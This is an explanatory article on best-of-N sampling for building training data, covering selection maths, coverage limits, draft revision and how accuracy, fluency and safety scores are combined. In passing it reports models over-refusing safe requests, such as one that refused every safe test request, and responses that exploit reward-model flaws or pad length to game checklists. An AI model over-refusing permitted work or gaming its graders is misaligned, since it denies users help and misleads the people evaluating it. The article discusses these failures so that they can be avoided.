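# Best-of-N sampling for curating training data: selecting responses for accuracy, fluency and safety, and what the selection says about preferences

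## How best-of-N selection produces training responses

Best-of-N sampling improves a language model's output by drawing N responses to the same prompt, scoring each one, and keeping the one with the highest score. Developers use it to answer users and to make training data. To make training data, they keep the highest-scoring response to each of many thousands of prompts, discard the rest, and train a model on the responses they kept. The scores usually reflect a few stated criteria, such as whether a response is accurate, fluent and safe.

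### Sampling, fine-tuning and scoring

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses an example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each step yields 32,000 probabilities that sum to one. To write a response, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Because each draw is random, the same prompt gives different responses on different runs. An early difference, such as "Yes" instead of "No", can change everything after it.

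Temperature controls how random the draws are. The model gives each token a raw score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. If two tokens have raw scores 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 0.5$ and 62% at $T = 2$. Near zero, the model picks the top token every time, so N draws give N copies of one response and there is nothing to select. A high temperature can lower the score of even the best response. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) drew eight responses per prompt and found that the average score of the best one fell from 3.41 at temperature 0.7 to 2.48 at 1.0. They needed 32 draws at the higher temperature to get back to 3.43, though the model they trained on higher-temperature responses wrote more varied text.

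Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example responses. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token in the example, given the text before it. Training minimises $-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $a_t$ is the t-th token, $s_t$ is everything before it, and $\pi$ is the model's probability. Pre-training uses the same loss on far more text, of rougher quality. Minimising this loss trains the model to imitate every example, including bad or mediocre ones, so the result depends heavily on who or what picks the examples.

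A judge scores the responses, and those scores determine which one is picked. The judge may be a human rater, an automatic checker such as a set of software tests, a language model with grading instructions, or a reward model, which is a model trained on comparisons to give any response a single number for quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using people's choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. The training fits the probability that people prefer summary A to summary B as $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A lead of one point means about a 73% chance of being preferred. The formula uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so comparing scores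 across prompts can be misleading.

A preference pair is a stored comparison of two responses to one prompt, with one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers use these pairs to train reward models, or to train language models directly. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the most common way to build them is to sample several responses from one model and have a judge say which it prefers. A best-of-N pool can therefore supply either single examples or pairs.

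### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts. The easiest source is the set from an earlier round of fine-tuning, although Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, warns that reuse can cause some overfitting.
2. Sample N candidates for each prompt from the base model, meaning the model as it stands before it trains on any of the selected responses. Together they form the prompt's candidate pool.
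3. Have the judge score every candidate.
4. Keep the winner, the candidate with the highest score in its pool.
5. Drop any prompt whose winner still falls short of a minimum standard.
6. Fine-tune on the remaining prompts, each with its winner.
7. If the budget allows, go back to step 2 and sample from the newly trained model.

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar to clean a shower, and N is 4. The responses and their scores out of ten are invented.

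| Candidate | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes. Together they clean better than either one does alone. | 1 |
| B | No. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which can injure your lungs. Use one or the other, and open a window. | 9 |
| C | No. | 6 |
| D | No, because bleach with vinegar it make chlorine the gas is danger. | 4 |

B has the highest score, so the developer adds the question to the training set with B as its answer. The developer discards the other three responses unless they want a preference pair, in which case A could be the rejected response. If the minimum score were 7 and B had never been sampled, C would have the highest score, a 6, and the developer would leave the question out of the dataset.

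Step 5 can remove most of the prompts. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a recommendation system made eight attempts at each of 6,000 prompts, and only 1,940 prompts (32%) produced a response that passed the check. Fine-tuning on those responses did not help. The smaller of two models never beat its starting point during development, and the larger one's test score fell from 0.237 to 0.211. That project kept the first response that passed for each prompt, not the best one. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) uses a rule closer to the textbook one. It keeps the top-scoring reasoning only if that reasoning makes the correct recommendation more likely than no reasoning would. Prompts can also be too easy. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) describes a method that sorts prompts by how many of their samples are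 correct, leaves out those with no correct samples, and limits the number of those with only correct samples.

Best-of-N selection needs more rules when it produces preference pairs. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) sampled four candidates per prompt and used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to grade them. The best eligible candidate became the chosen response, and the worst of the other three became the rejected one. It kept a pair only if the two grades differed by at least a point and the chosen response had the longer final answer. The length condition adds a preference for longer answers to the data, whether or not Gemini's grades favored them.

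The model that generates the candidates can be different from the one trained on them. *Marathoner* (2026) ran a strong model, Kimi K3, on 53,000 tasks through three agent programs, kept the 40,820 runs that passed every test, and fine-tuned a separate nine-billion-parameter model on them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, sampled four candidates per query from a version that had already been through reinforcement learning. Filtering for correct answers, sound reasoning and agreement across the four left about a million examples. An earlier checkpoint was then trained on these examples, because the sampling model's range of outputs had become too narrow for further training.

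### One winner per prompt, or the top K overall

Step 4 has an alternative. Instead of taking the best response to each prompt, a developer can put every response to every prompt in one list and keep the K highest scores. Lambert's worked example has five prompts with four responses each:

| Prompt | Scores | Best per prompt | Top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
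| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Both rules keep five responses, but the second keeps two for prompt 3 and none for prompt 5. If prompt 5 is the only one about medication doses, for example, the model gets no training on that topic.

A score of 0.7 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 0.7 on another, because the usual training of a reward model depends only on score gaps within a prompt. Adding 10 to every score on one prompt doesn't change the winner there, but it can fill the top K with responses to that prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how much this matters, mostly on a set of responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the top 30% by raw score gave sets with an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33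 for six reward models, against 2.83 for a random pick. Subtracting each prompt's typical score, which leaves the ranking within every prompt unchanged, made the selected sets worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The score differences between prompts therefore carried information about quality, even though the usual training objective does not determine them. In a separate experiment, the reward model that was best at ranking responses within a prompt selected a worse overall set than one also trained to match each prompt's average rating. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, which compare responses to one prompt, is thus a poor guide to how well a reward model will do at top-K selection.

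These figures measure the ratings of the selected responses, but a highly rated set can still be unbalanced training data. Selecting by raw score favoured prompts whose candidates were already good. A common compromise is to cap the number of responses kept per prompt. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) kept at most two successful runs per question so that questions the model often gets right would not crowd out the others.

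### Three methods it resembles

When best-of-N is used to answer a user, the steps are the same up to the choice of a winner. The software then shows the winner to the user and leaves the model unchanged; the reward model serves "as a reranker rather than as a training objective", in the words of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Answering with the best of 64 means generating 64 responses to every question, a tradeoff that *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) aims to manage. Curation generates candidates only once per training prompt, and afterwards the trained model answers with a single sample. Curation can still require many generations. Patel calculates that ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts come to a million generations for 100,000 examples.

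Most papers call best-of-N curation "rejection sampling fine-tuning", after statistical rejection sampling, which is a different procedure. Patel traces the statistical method to John von Neumann in 1951. It produces samples from a known distribution $p$ when you can only draw from another distribution, $q$. It needs a constant $M$ large enough that $p(y) \le M q(y)$ for every $y$. You draw $y$ from $q$, accept it with probability $p(y)/(M q(y))$, and otherwise draw again. The accepted samples follow $p$ exactly. Best-of-N has no stated target distribution and no acceptance probability. Whether it keeps a response depends on the other responses in the pool. Candidate C, which scored 6, loses to B but would have won in a pool of A, D and another response like them.

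Reinforcement learning also samples and scores responses, but it updates the model on both good and bad ones. GRPO, a widely used version, gives each response a weight equal to its score minus the average for its prompt, divided by the standard deviation. For the bleach question, the average is 5 and the weights are −1.37 for A, +1.37 for B, +0.34 for C and −0.34 for D. Training pushes down the probability of A as strongly as it raises the probability of B. Best-of-N curation gives B a weight of 1 and the rest 0, so the model gets no direct signal that A was dangerous.

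Training only on correct responses loses less accuracy than one might expect, at least in mathematics. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using four responses per problem. Their seven-billion-parameter model averaged 23.6% on three benchmarks before training, 52.3% after training on correct responses only, and 56.3% after GRPO. Training on correct responses improved the model faster at first but then fell behind as the model's outputs became less varied. However, they drew fresh samples throughout training, which makes their version closer to reinforcement learning than training on a fixed dataset would be.

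### Origins, and why developers still use it

Best-of-N began as a simple substitute for reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues sampled N summaries at temperature 0.7 and took the one their reward model scored highest, which they described as a mildly optimised policy "requiring no training". People compared some of the selected summaries with others, and the team used those comparisons to train the next reward model. A year later, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), which answered questions with the help of a web browser, picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the plain model's 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a version trained with reinforcement learning. By 2023, Dong and colleagues had built best-of-N into a training loop that teaches the model to produce in one attempt what previously took many. Google's LaMDA, Meta's Llama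 2 and Llama 3, and DeepSeek-R1 also used versions of the selection step.

Much of the appeal of best-of-N selection is its simplicity. Dong and colleagues could load one model at a time, while PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning method, typically needed four in memory at once. Their runs took five to seven hours, compared with almost nine for the fastest PPO run, and reached a higher reward (2.29 against 2.08). However, memory limits had forced them to use a lighter form of training for PPO.

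They also called the method more stable, but its stability seems to depend on a base model that is already fairly competent. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained three small models on the top-ranked of eight responses to school mathematics problems. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, collapsed. Its average score on English-language mathematics tests fell from 19.8% to 8.7%, while GRPO raised it to 25.6%. The two larger models improved and finished about a point behind GRPO.

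Best-of-N selection produces the training data before training begins, so people can read it first. This advantage is the hardest to match with reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues recommend reading the data to catch responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model, and to set the sampling temperature by raising it until odd symbols start to appear in the selected responses. Lambert suggests a simple control that a fixed dataset also makes possible, which is to train a second model on responses picked at random from the same pools and see whether the judge's picks do any better.

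## What taking the best of N does to the range of responses

Keeping only the highest-scoring of each set of N candidates makes good responses more common in the training data than in the base model's output. The size of this increase is simple to calculate if we assume that the judge always gives the best response the highest score and that the candidates are independent samples.

### The winner's distribution

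Suppose the base model gives only four responses to the bleach and vinegar question, A, D, C and B from worst to best, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. C (the bare "No.") wins a pool of four when at least one candidate is C and none is B. The chance that none is B is $0.9^4$, or 66%. The chance that every candidate is A or D is $0.7^4$, or 24%. Subtracting this leaves a 42% chance that C wins.

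The same reasoning works for any response $y$:

$$P(y \text{ wins}) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Here $F(y)$ is the quantile of $y$, the share of the base model's responses to the prompt that score no higher than $y$ does. $F^-(y)$ is the share that score strictly lower. So $F(y)^N$ is the chance that no candidate beats $y$, and $F^-(y)^N$ is the chance that every candidate is worse than $y$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove the formula for a model with finitely many possible responses and no tied scores. For the bleach question it gives:

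| Response | Base model | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dangerous) | 40% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |
| D (garbled) | 30% | 21% | under 1% | under 1% |
| C (correct but bare) | 20% | 42% | 18% | under 1% |
| B (best) | 10% | 34% | 81% | over 99% |

With four candidates, the most common winner is C, not B. A middling response can gain from a small pool and lose from a large one. The formula uses only the order of the scores, so changing B's score without changing its rank would produce the same table.

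Real models can write an enormous number of different responses to most prompts, each with a tiny probability, so a response's quantile behaves like a continuous number $u$ between 0 and 1. The winner's probability density at quantile $u$ is $N u^{N-1}$, the derivative of $u^N$. The base model's responses are spread evenly over the quantiles, so their density is 1 everywhere. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $u$ by $N u^{N-1}$.

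Selection makes a response at most N times as likely, and only at the very top of the quality range. A response of median quality becomes half as likely with four candidates and 1/2,048 as likely with 16. Selection makes responses more likely above the 63rd percentile for N = 4, the 83rd for N = 16 and the 94th for N = 64, and less likely below those points.

A judge that scores out of ten will give many responses the same score, and if it breaks ties at random, selection doesn't favor any of the tied responses over the others. The extreme case is a checker that only passes or fails responses. The selected response is then a random one of those that passed, so with a larger pool more prompts get a passing response, but prompts that already had one don't get a better one.

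### What each extra candidate adds

Three standard measures summarise the effect of N when ties are negligible.

| N | Win rate against one fresh sample, $N/(N+1)$ | KL divergence in nats, $\log N - (N-1)/N$ | Average gain for normally distributed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 standard deviations |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |

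The win rate is the chance that the best of N candidates beats one new response from the base model. Without ties, it is N/(N + 1). Beirami and colleagues explain this by treating the N candidates and the new response as N + 1 draws from the same model. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, so the new response wins with a chance of 1 in N + 1. Ties, if counted as half a win, can only lower the win rate. For a model with two equally likely responses, it never gets above 75%, however large N is.

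Returns diminish as N grows because each new candidate is less likely to beat the current best. Adding one candidate to a pool of N gives it a 1/(N + 1) chance of becoming the winner. That is 20% for the fifth candidate, 5.9% for the 17th and 1.5% for the 65th, though each takes about as much compute to generate as the first. With 6,400 generations, you can select winners for 1,600 prompts at N = 4, or for 100 prompts at N = 64. Unless prompts are scarce, the smaller pool often seems the better choice.

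The average gain in score depends on the shape of the score distribution as well as on N. If scores follow a bell curve, going from 4 candidates to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations, and going from 16 to 64 adds less than 0.6. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average winner scores 8.0 with 4 candidates, 9.4 with 16 and 9.8 with 64. An exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, gives gains of 1.08, 2.38 and 3.74 standard deviations for the same values of N, so each fourfold increase adds about as much as the last. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that the tails of the base model's scores limit how much any such method can improve them. All these gains are also proportional to the spread of scores within one prompt, so if the base model answers a prompt about equally well every time,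 even 64 candidates will not help much.

KL divergence measures how far the winners' distribution has moved from the base model's. It is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the factor $N u^{N-1}$. That logarithm is $\log N + (N-1)\log u$, and the average of $\log u$ over winners is $-1/N$, so the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) treats this number as the amount of optimisation applied, and compares it with sampling until a response falls in some chosen subset, where the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. Taking the best of 16 therefore moves the distribution as far as drawing only from the top 16% of responses.

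Best-of-N is a poor way to move a model far from its original distribution, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. In summarisation, OpenAI had typically used reinforcement learning to move models about 10 nats from the original before true quality started to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-N would take about 60,000 candidates per prompt.

Researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues, long used $\log N - (N-1)/N$ as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. In the bleach example, the true value at N = 4 is 0.59 nats, close to the formula's 0.64, but at N = 64 it is 2.29, well below the formula's 3.17. Once B wins almost every time, adding candidates barely changes the true divergence.

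The formula is exact when scores are continuous and never tie, and nearly exact when every response is very unlikely. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For N = 16 and a $\delta$ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. Long answers usually meet the condition, but short factual ones may not. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already loose at around 20 candidates with Google's Gemma 9B. Published comparisons that use the formula overstate how far best-of-N moved the model, which makes best-of-N look slightly worse than it is.

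### The best win rate for a given KL divergence

Developers usually want better responses without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, and they use KL divergence as a rough measure of the change. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out the highest win rate any method could reach at a given divergence. The optimal method multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $u$ by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where the constant $c$ sets the divergence. Best-of-N uses $u^{N-1}$ instead, but the two methods' win rates are almost the same. At the divergence of best-of-4, the optimum is 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4. The gap is widest at N = 2, where it is still under one percentage point.

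The optimal rule is also the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is the quantile instead of the raw score. Gui and colleagues prefer the quantile because comparisons between responses show only which is better, not by how much. Best-of-N is also close to optimal on average score, at least if scores are normally distributed. In that case, no method with a divergence of $D$ nats can raise the average by more than $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations. At the divergence of best-of-16, that limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 achieves 1.77.

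Two other papers reach a similar conclusion by a different route. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N approaches the solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning as responses get longer, provided N grows exponentially with their length. The proof assumes a simplified model that draws each token independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the comparison to models whose next token depends on earlier ones. When there are only a few possible responses, best-of-N and KL-constrained reinforcement learning can favour different ones. In an example with three responses, Beirami and colleagues found that the two methods produced very different mixtures of responses but nearly the same trade-off between win rate and divergence.

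The near-optimality result assumes that scores are continuous, with no ties, and that the same score is used both to select responses and to judge which response wins. It also depends on win rate being the right goal. Gui and colleagues say it isn't when scores have an absolute scale, because win rate counts small and large wins the same. Fixing a comma and removing a fatal dosing error would each count as one win. KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of side effects. In Gui and colleagues' experiments, trained models differed widely in response length, but the estimated divergence did not reflect this.

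The choice of measure matters even more when the judge makes mistakes. Earlier theory found best-of-N suboptimal for average true quality. But Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, showed that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor for win rate, if the developer chooses N well.

Sampling until a response reaches a fixed score can give a higher win rate than best-of-N for the same average number of samples. A threshold that accepts only the top sixteenth of responses takes 16 samples on average and has a win rate of 96.9%, but it moves the model further than best-of-16 does, 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. At the same divergence as best-of-16, a threshold gives a win rate of 92.0%, two points lower than best-of-16. A developer who cares mostly about quality per generation might reasonably prefer the top-sixteenth threshold, although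 they would have to know which score marks it for each prompt.

### Selection can only find what the base model writes

Every winner is a response that the base model produced by itself. If a certain kind of answer has probability $p$, a pool of N contains at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^N$:

| Chance per sample | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
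| 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% | 99.9% |

An answer that the model gives 1% of the time is missing from 85% of pools of 16 candidates, and a pool needs 299 candidates to have a 95% chance of including it. When the only good answers are this rare, the winner is often just the best of a bad pool, so the curation procedure needs a minimum standard as well as a ranking.

As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a standard language model gives every allowed sequence of tokens some chance, unless the sampling software rules tokens out. But a good response must be likely enough to appear among the N candidates. Suppose a better model gives good responses M times the probability that the base model does. Sriraman and Block show that in some cases, even with a perfect judge, no method that only samples from the base model and scores the responses can match the better model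 with far fewer than M candidates.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average across prompts can be badly misleading. Suppose a model averages 1% accuracy on 100 mathematics problems. If it has a 1% chance on each problem, pools of 16 responses per problem will contain correct answers to about 15 of them. If it always solves one problem and never solves the other 99, pools of any size will contain a correct answer to only one.

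Improving the base model helps most on prompts it rarely gets right. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calculates that a small rise in $p$, the chance that a single response is correct, raises the chance that at least one of $N$ responses is correct by $N(1-p)^{N-1}$ times as much. With ten candidates, the multiplier is 10 when $p$ is near zero and one hundred-millionth when $p$ is 0.9. But raising $p$ is hard. The paper tested a sampling penalty meant to make the candidates more varied on two sets of mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose by 5.27 points on GSM8K, where single-sample accuracy was 72%, but by only 3.09 points on MATH, where it was 32%.

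Best-of-N sampling returns a correct answer only if the pool contains one and the judge scores it highest. A perfect judge always picks a correct answer when there is one, so the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as N grows. According to Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, it can shrink much more slowly with an imperfect judge, because correct answers have to outscore the highest-scoring wrong ones.

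### Revising a draft instead

One way to get around the coverage limit is to sample from a stronger model, as *Marathoner* did. Another is to have the model revise a draft. A revision starts from existing text, so it can produce answers the model would seldom write in a single attempt. Successive revisions are not independent samples, so the formulas for best-of-N don't apply to them.

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) builds training data by having a language model criticise an answer, rewrite it using the criticism, and compare the old and new versions for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If the model picks the new version, the cycle repeats from there, up to ten times. Otherwise, it keeps the old version and stops.

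For the comparison with best-of-N, the same model wrote ten separate answers to each query, and the best one was selected with a prompt. GPT-4 preferred the revised answer to the best of the ten 98.4% of the time. Revision took an average of 3.4 rounds of three prompts each, or roughly ten model calls, about as many as writing the ten separate answers.

A 98.4% win rate against the best of ten samples is startlingly high. The best of M samples beats the best of ten with probability M/(M + 10), so matching that rate by sampling alone would take about 615 candidates. Revision may produce answers that are that rare. But GPT-4 judged the comparison, and it may have favored something about revised text other than its quality. The prompt used to choose among the ten answers may also have worked badly. Without human ratings or an objective check, the win rate isn't enough to tell these explanations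 apart.

Cayir and colleagues ran one test that needed no model as judge, in which the task was to find the acronym for a given title. Revised answers were right 81.2% of the time and single-attempt answers 74.8%. The gain is real but much smaller, and the comparison is with one attempt, not the best of ten.

Revision worked less well when the model didn't compare versions. Its fifth revision beat its second only 33% of the time, compared with 81% when it had to prefer each new version before continuing. The comparisons were less reliable near the end. When the model was asked again to choose between its final answer and the revision it had rejected, it picked each about half the time, so where it stopped was partly due to chance.

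The revised data also produced better models. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were each trained once on the revised answers and once on the original ones from a public dataset. Four language models acting as judges preferred the versions trained on revised answers in 61.6% to 72.1% of comparisons, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as over 74%. No version was trained on best-of-ten winners, so the experiment doesn't show whether revision makes better training data than selection.

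## Accuracy, fluency and safety as criteria, and ways to combine them

Best-of-N selection requires a single ranking of the candidates, but people want responses to be accurate, fluent and safe. A developer has to define each criterion so that a judge can score it, then decide how to choose when the most accurate candidate is not the safest. Even with fixed scores, each of six candidates can win under a different way of combining the criteria.

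### What each criterion measures

Accuracy measures whether a response answers the question and how much of what it claims is true. Fluency measures how easily a reader can follow the text, which depends on grammar, word choice and sentence order. Safety measures how likely and how serious any harm would be if someone acted on the response. Hard cases show whether a judge scores the three separately. The scores out of ten are invented.

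| Hard case | Example | Accuracy | Fluency | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent falsehood | "Antibiotics shorten a cold by killing the virus that causes it." | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Clumsy truth | "For the cold antibiotic not work, is virus." | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Useless refusal | "I can't help with killing," in reply to "How can I kill a Python process?" | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Dangerous truth | Correct instructions for disabling a building's fire alarms unnoticed | 10 | 10 | 0 |

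The refusal gets a zero for accuracy even though it contains no false claims. A judge that only counted errors would give it full marks. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a Google dialogue model, addresses this with two measures. Both count the responses whose claims about the outside world are supported by authoritative sources. Groundedness divides that count by the number of responses that make any claims about the outside world, while informativeness divides it by the number of all responses. A reply such as "That's a great idea" makes no such claims, so it lowers informativeness but leaves groundedness unchanged.

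Thoppilan and colleagues point out that support from a source does not guarantee accuracy. A response can faithfully repeat an out-of-date page, and a true statement may have no available source to confirm it. A correct final answer can also rest on bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics criteria that penalise spurious steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

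Fluency is easy to confuse with length and confidence. "No." is a fluent reply, though it may leave out too much. Adding three paragraphs of background or changing "probably" to "certainly" doesn't make a reply more fluent. Judges often reward length anyway, so it is worth scoring the same response before and after padding it. Length can also hide important information. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on medical checklists replied to "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had written for that message, including one against burying the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

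Safety depends on what the response contains, and refusing is only one way to achieve it. Someone who asks about bleach and vinegar and gets no answer may go ahead and mix them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with training that focuses on refusals. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details in reply to a question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the same information was requested in more suspicious words.

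Researchers trained a model to be as helpful as possible within a safety policy and compared it with a matched model trained to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the other model, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The researchers scored helpfulness separately from safety, on a scale from 1 to 4. A flat refusal gets a 1 even if it is safe, general safety advice a 2, a partial answer or a useful alternative a 3, and a full answer a 4.

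### Splitting a criterion into yes/no questions

A broad question about safety leaves a lot to the judge. When OpenAI asked people to rank replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some of them favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced such judgements with yes/no statements that they called propositions. Examples are "the response refuses", "the response judges the user" and "the response complies with at least part of the request". Rules then sort responses into tiers, depending on what the policy requires for the prompt. In simplified form, two of the rules are:

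| Policy for the prompt | Ideal | Less good | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuses without judging the user | Refuses and judges the user | Complies |
| Comply | Complies and is helpful | Complies but is not helpful | Does not comply |

These rules change which response wins. "I can't help with that" is ideal for a request the policy forbids and unacceptable for the question about the Python process. A judge asked only for the less harmful response could pick it in both cases. The rules also favor a refusal that doesn't scold the user over an equally safe one that does.

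A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. Mu and colleagues combined about 20 such probabilities in a weighted sum and added it to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. They fitted the weights on synthetic responses whose correct order followed from the rules. On prompts that called for a refusal, the helpfulness score alone did not separate perfect refusals, flawed refusals and forbidden content. Adding the rule-based score put all three in the right order.

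Mu and colleagues mainly used these scores in reinforcement learning. They also made fine-tuning examples by sampling responses until one passed the checks for an ideal response, which is close to best-of-N curation. Members of the team then rated the trained models without knowing which was which:

| Training data or method | Responses with no unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
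| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human ratings was the safest, but it refused 15% of safe requests. An earlier version had refused every safe request in the test and still earned a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced the over-refusal to the training data, where only a third of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal that raters had marked down. Best-of-N selection on safety alone would have the same weakness, since a refusal is often the safest candidate.

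Since 2025, researchers have extended the idea to rubrics, which are checklists written for individual prompts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, guided by a reference answer. Models trained with these rubrics did better than a model trained with one generic checklist, whose items (such as "response is concise") did not cover what each question required. Different items can also have different judges. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code to check the items that have a definite answer and a language model to check the others.

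One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics shows why adding up item scores can be dangerous. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidosis all at once is risky, so the reference answer is about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula and 5 for the safe dose. A response that applies the formula (5), uses the patient's figures (3) and interprets them correctly (2), but recommends the full 780, gets 9 points after a one-point penalty. This dangerous response scores higher than one that states only the right dose, which gets 5.

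### Ways to combine the scores

Suppose a pool has six candidates with these scores out of ten:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Fluency | Safety | Sum | Sum with accuracy tripled | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 | 38 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 9 | 25 | 37 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 8 | 22 | 36 | 7 |
| D | 10 | 8 | 3 | 21 | 41 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 9 | 10 | 22 | 28 | 3 |
| F | 8 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 37 | 4 |

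The usual composite score is a weighted sum, $S = \sum_i w_i s_i$, where $s_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. With equal weights, B wins. If accuracy has three times the weight of each other criterion, D wins despite having the lowest safety score in the pool.

A gate removes every candidate that scores below a minimum on one criterion, and the judge ranks the rest by another. A safety gate at 7 removes A and D, and F wins if accuracy decides among the others. Safety scores above the minimum don't affect the ranking, so E's 10 gives it no advantage.

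The minimum rule ranks candidates by their lowest score, so C wins with a 7. This makes sense if one serious flaw ruins a response. However, scores of 7, 7 and 7 rank the same as 7, 10 and 10, and a 4 for fluency counts against a response as much as a 4 for safety.

No choice of weights gives C the highest weighted sum. The average of B's and F's scores is 7, 7 and 9, which matches C on accuracy and fluency and beats it on safety. So if safety has any weight, B or F must have a higher sum than C, and if it has none, D beats C. For the same reason, A can't beat both D and F. A developer who wants balanced responses may therefore find that no weights select them, and need a different kind of rule.

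One cautious option is to drop only dominated candidates. A candidate is dominated if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule needs no weights, but it removes no candidates from this pool. With three unrelated criteria and no ties, an average of 3.7 candidates out of 6 remain, or 6.5 out of 16, so the developer still needs another rule to choose among them.

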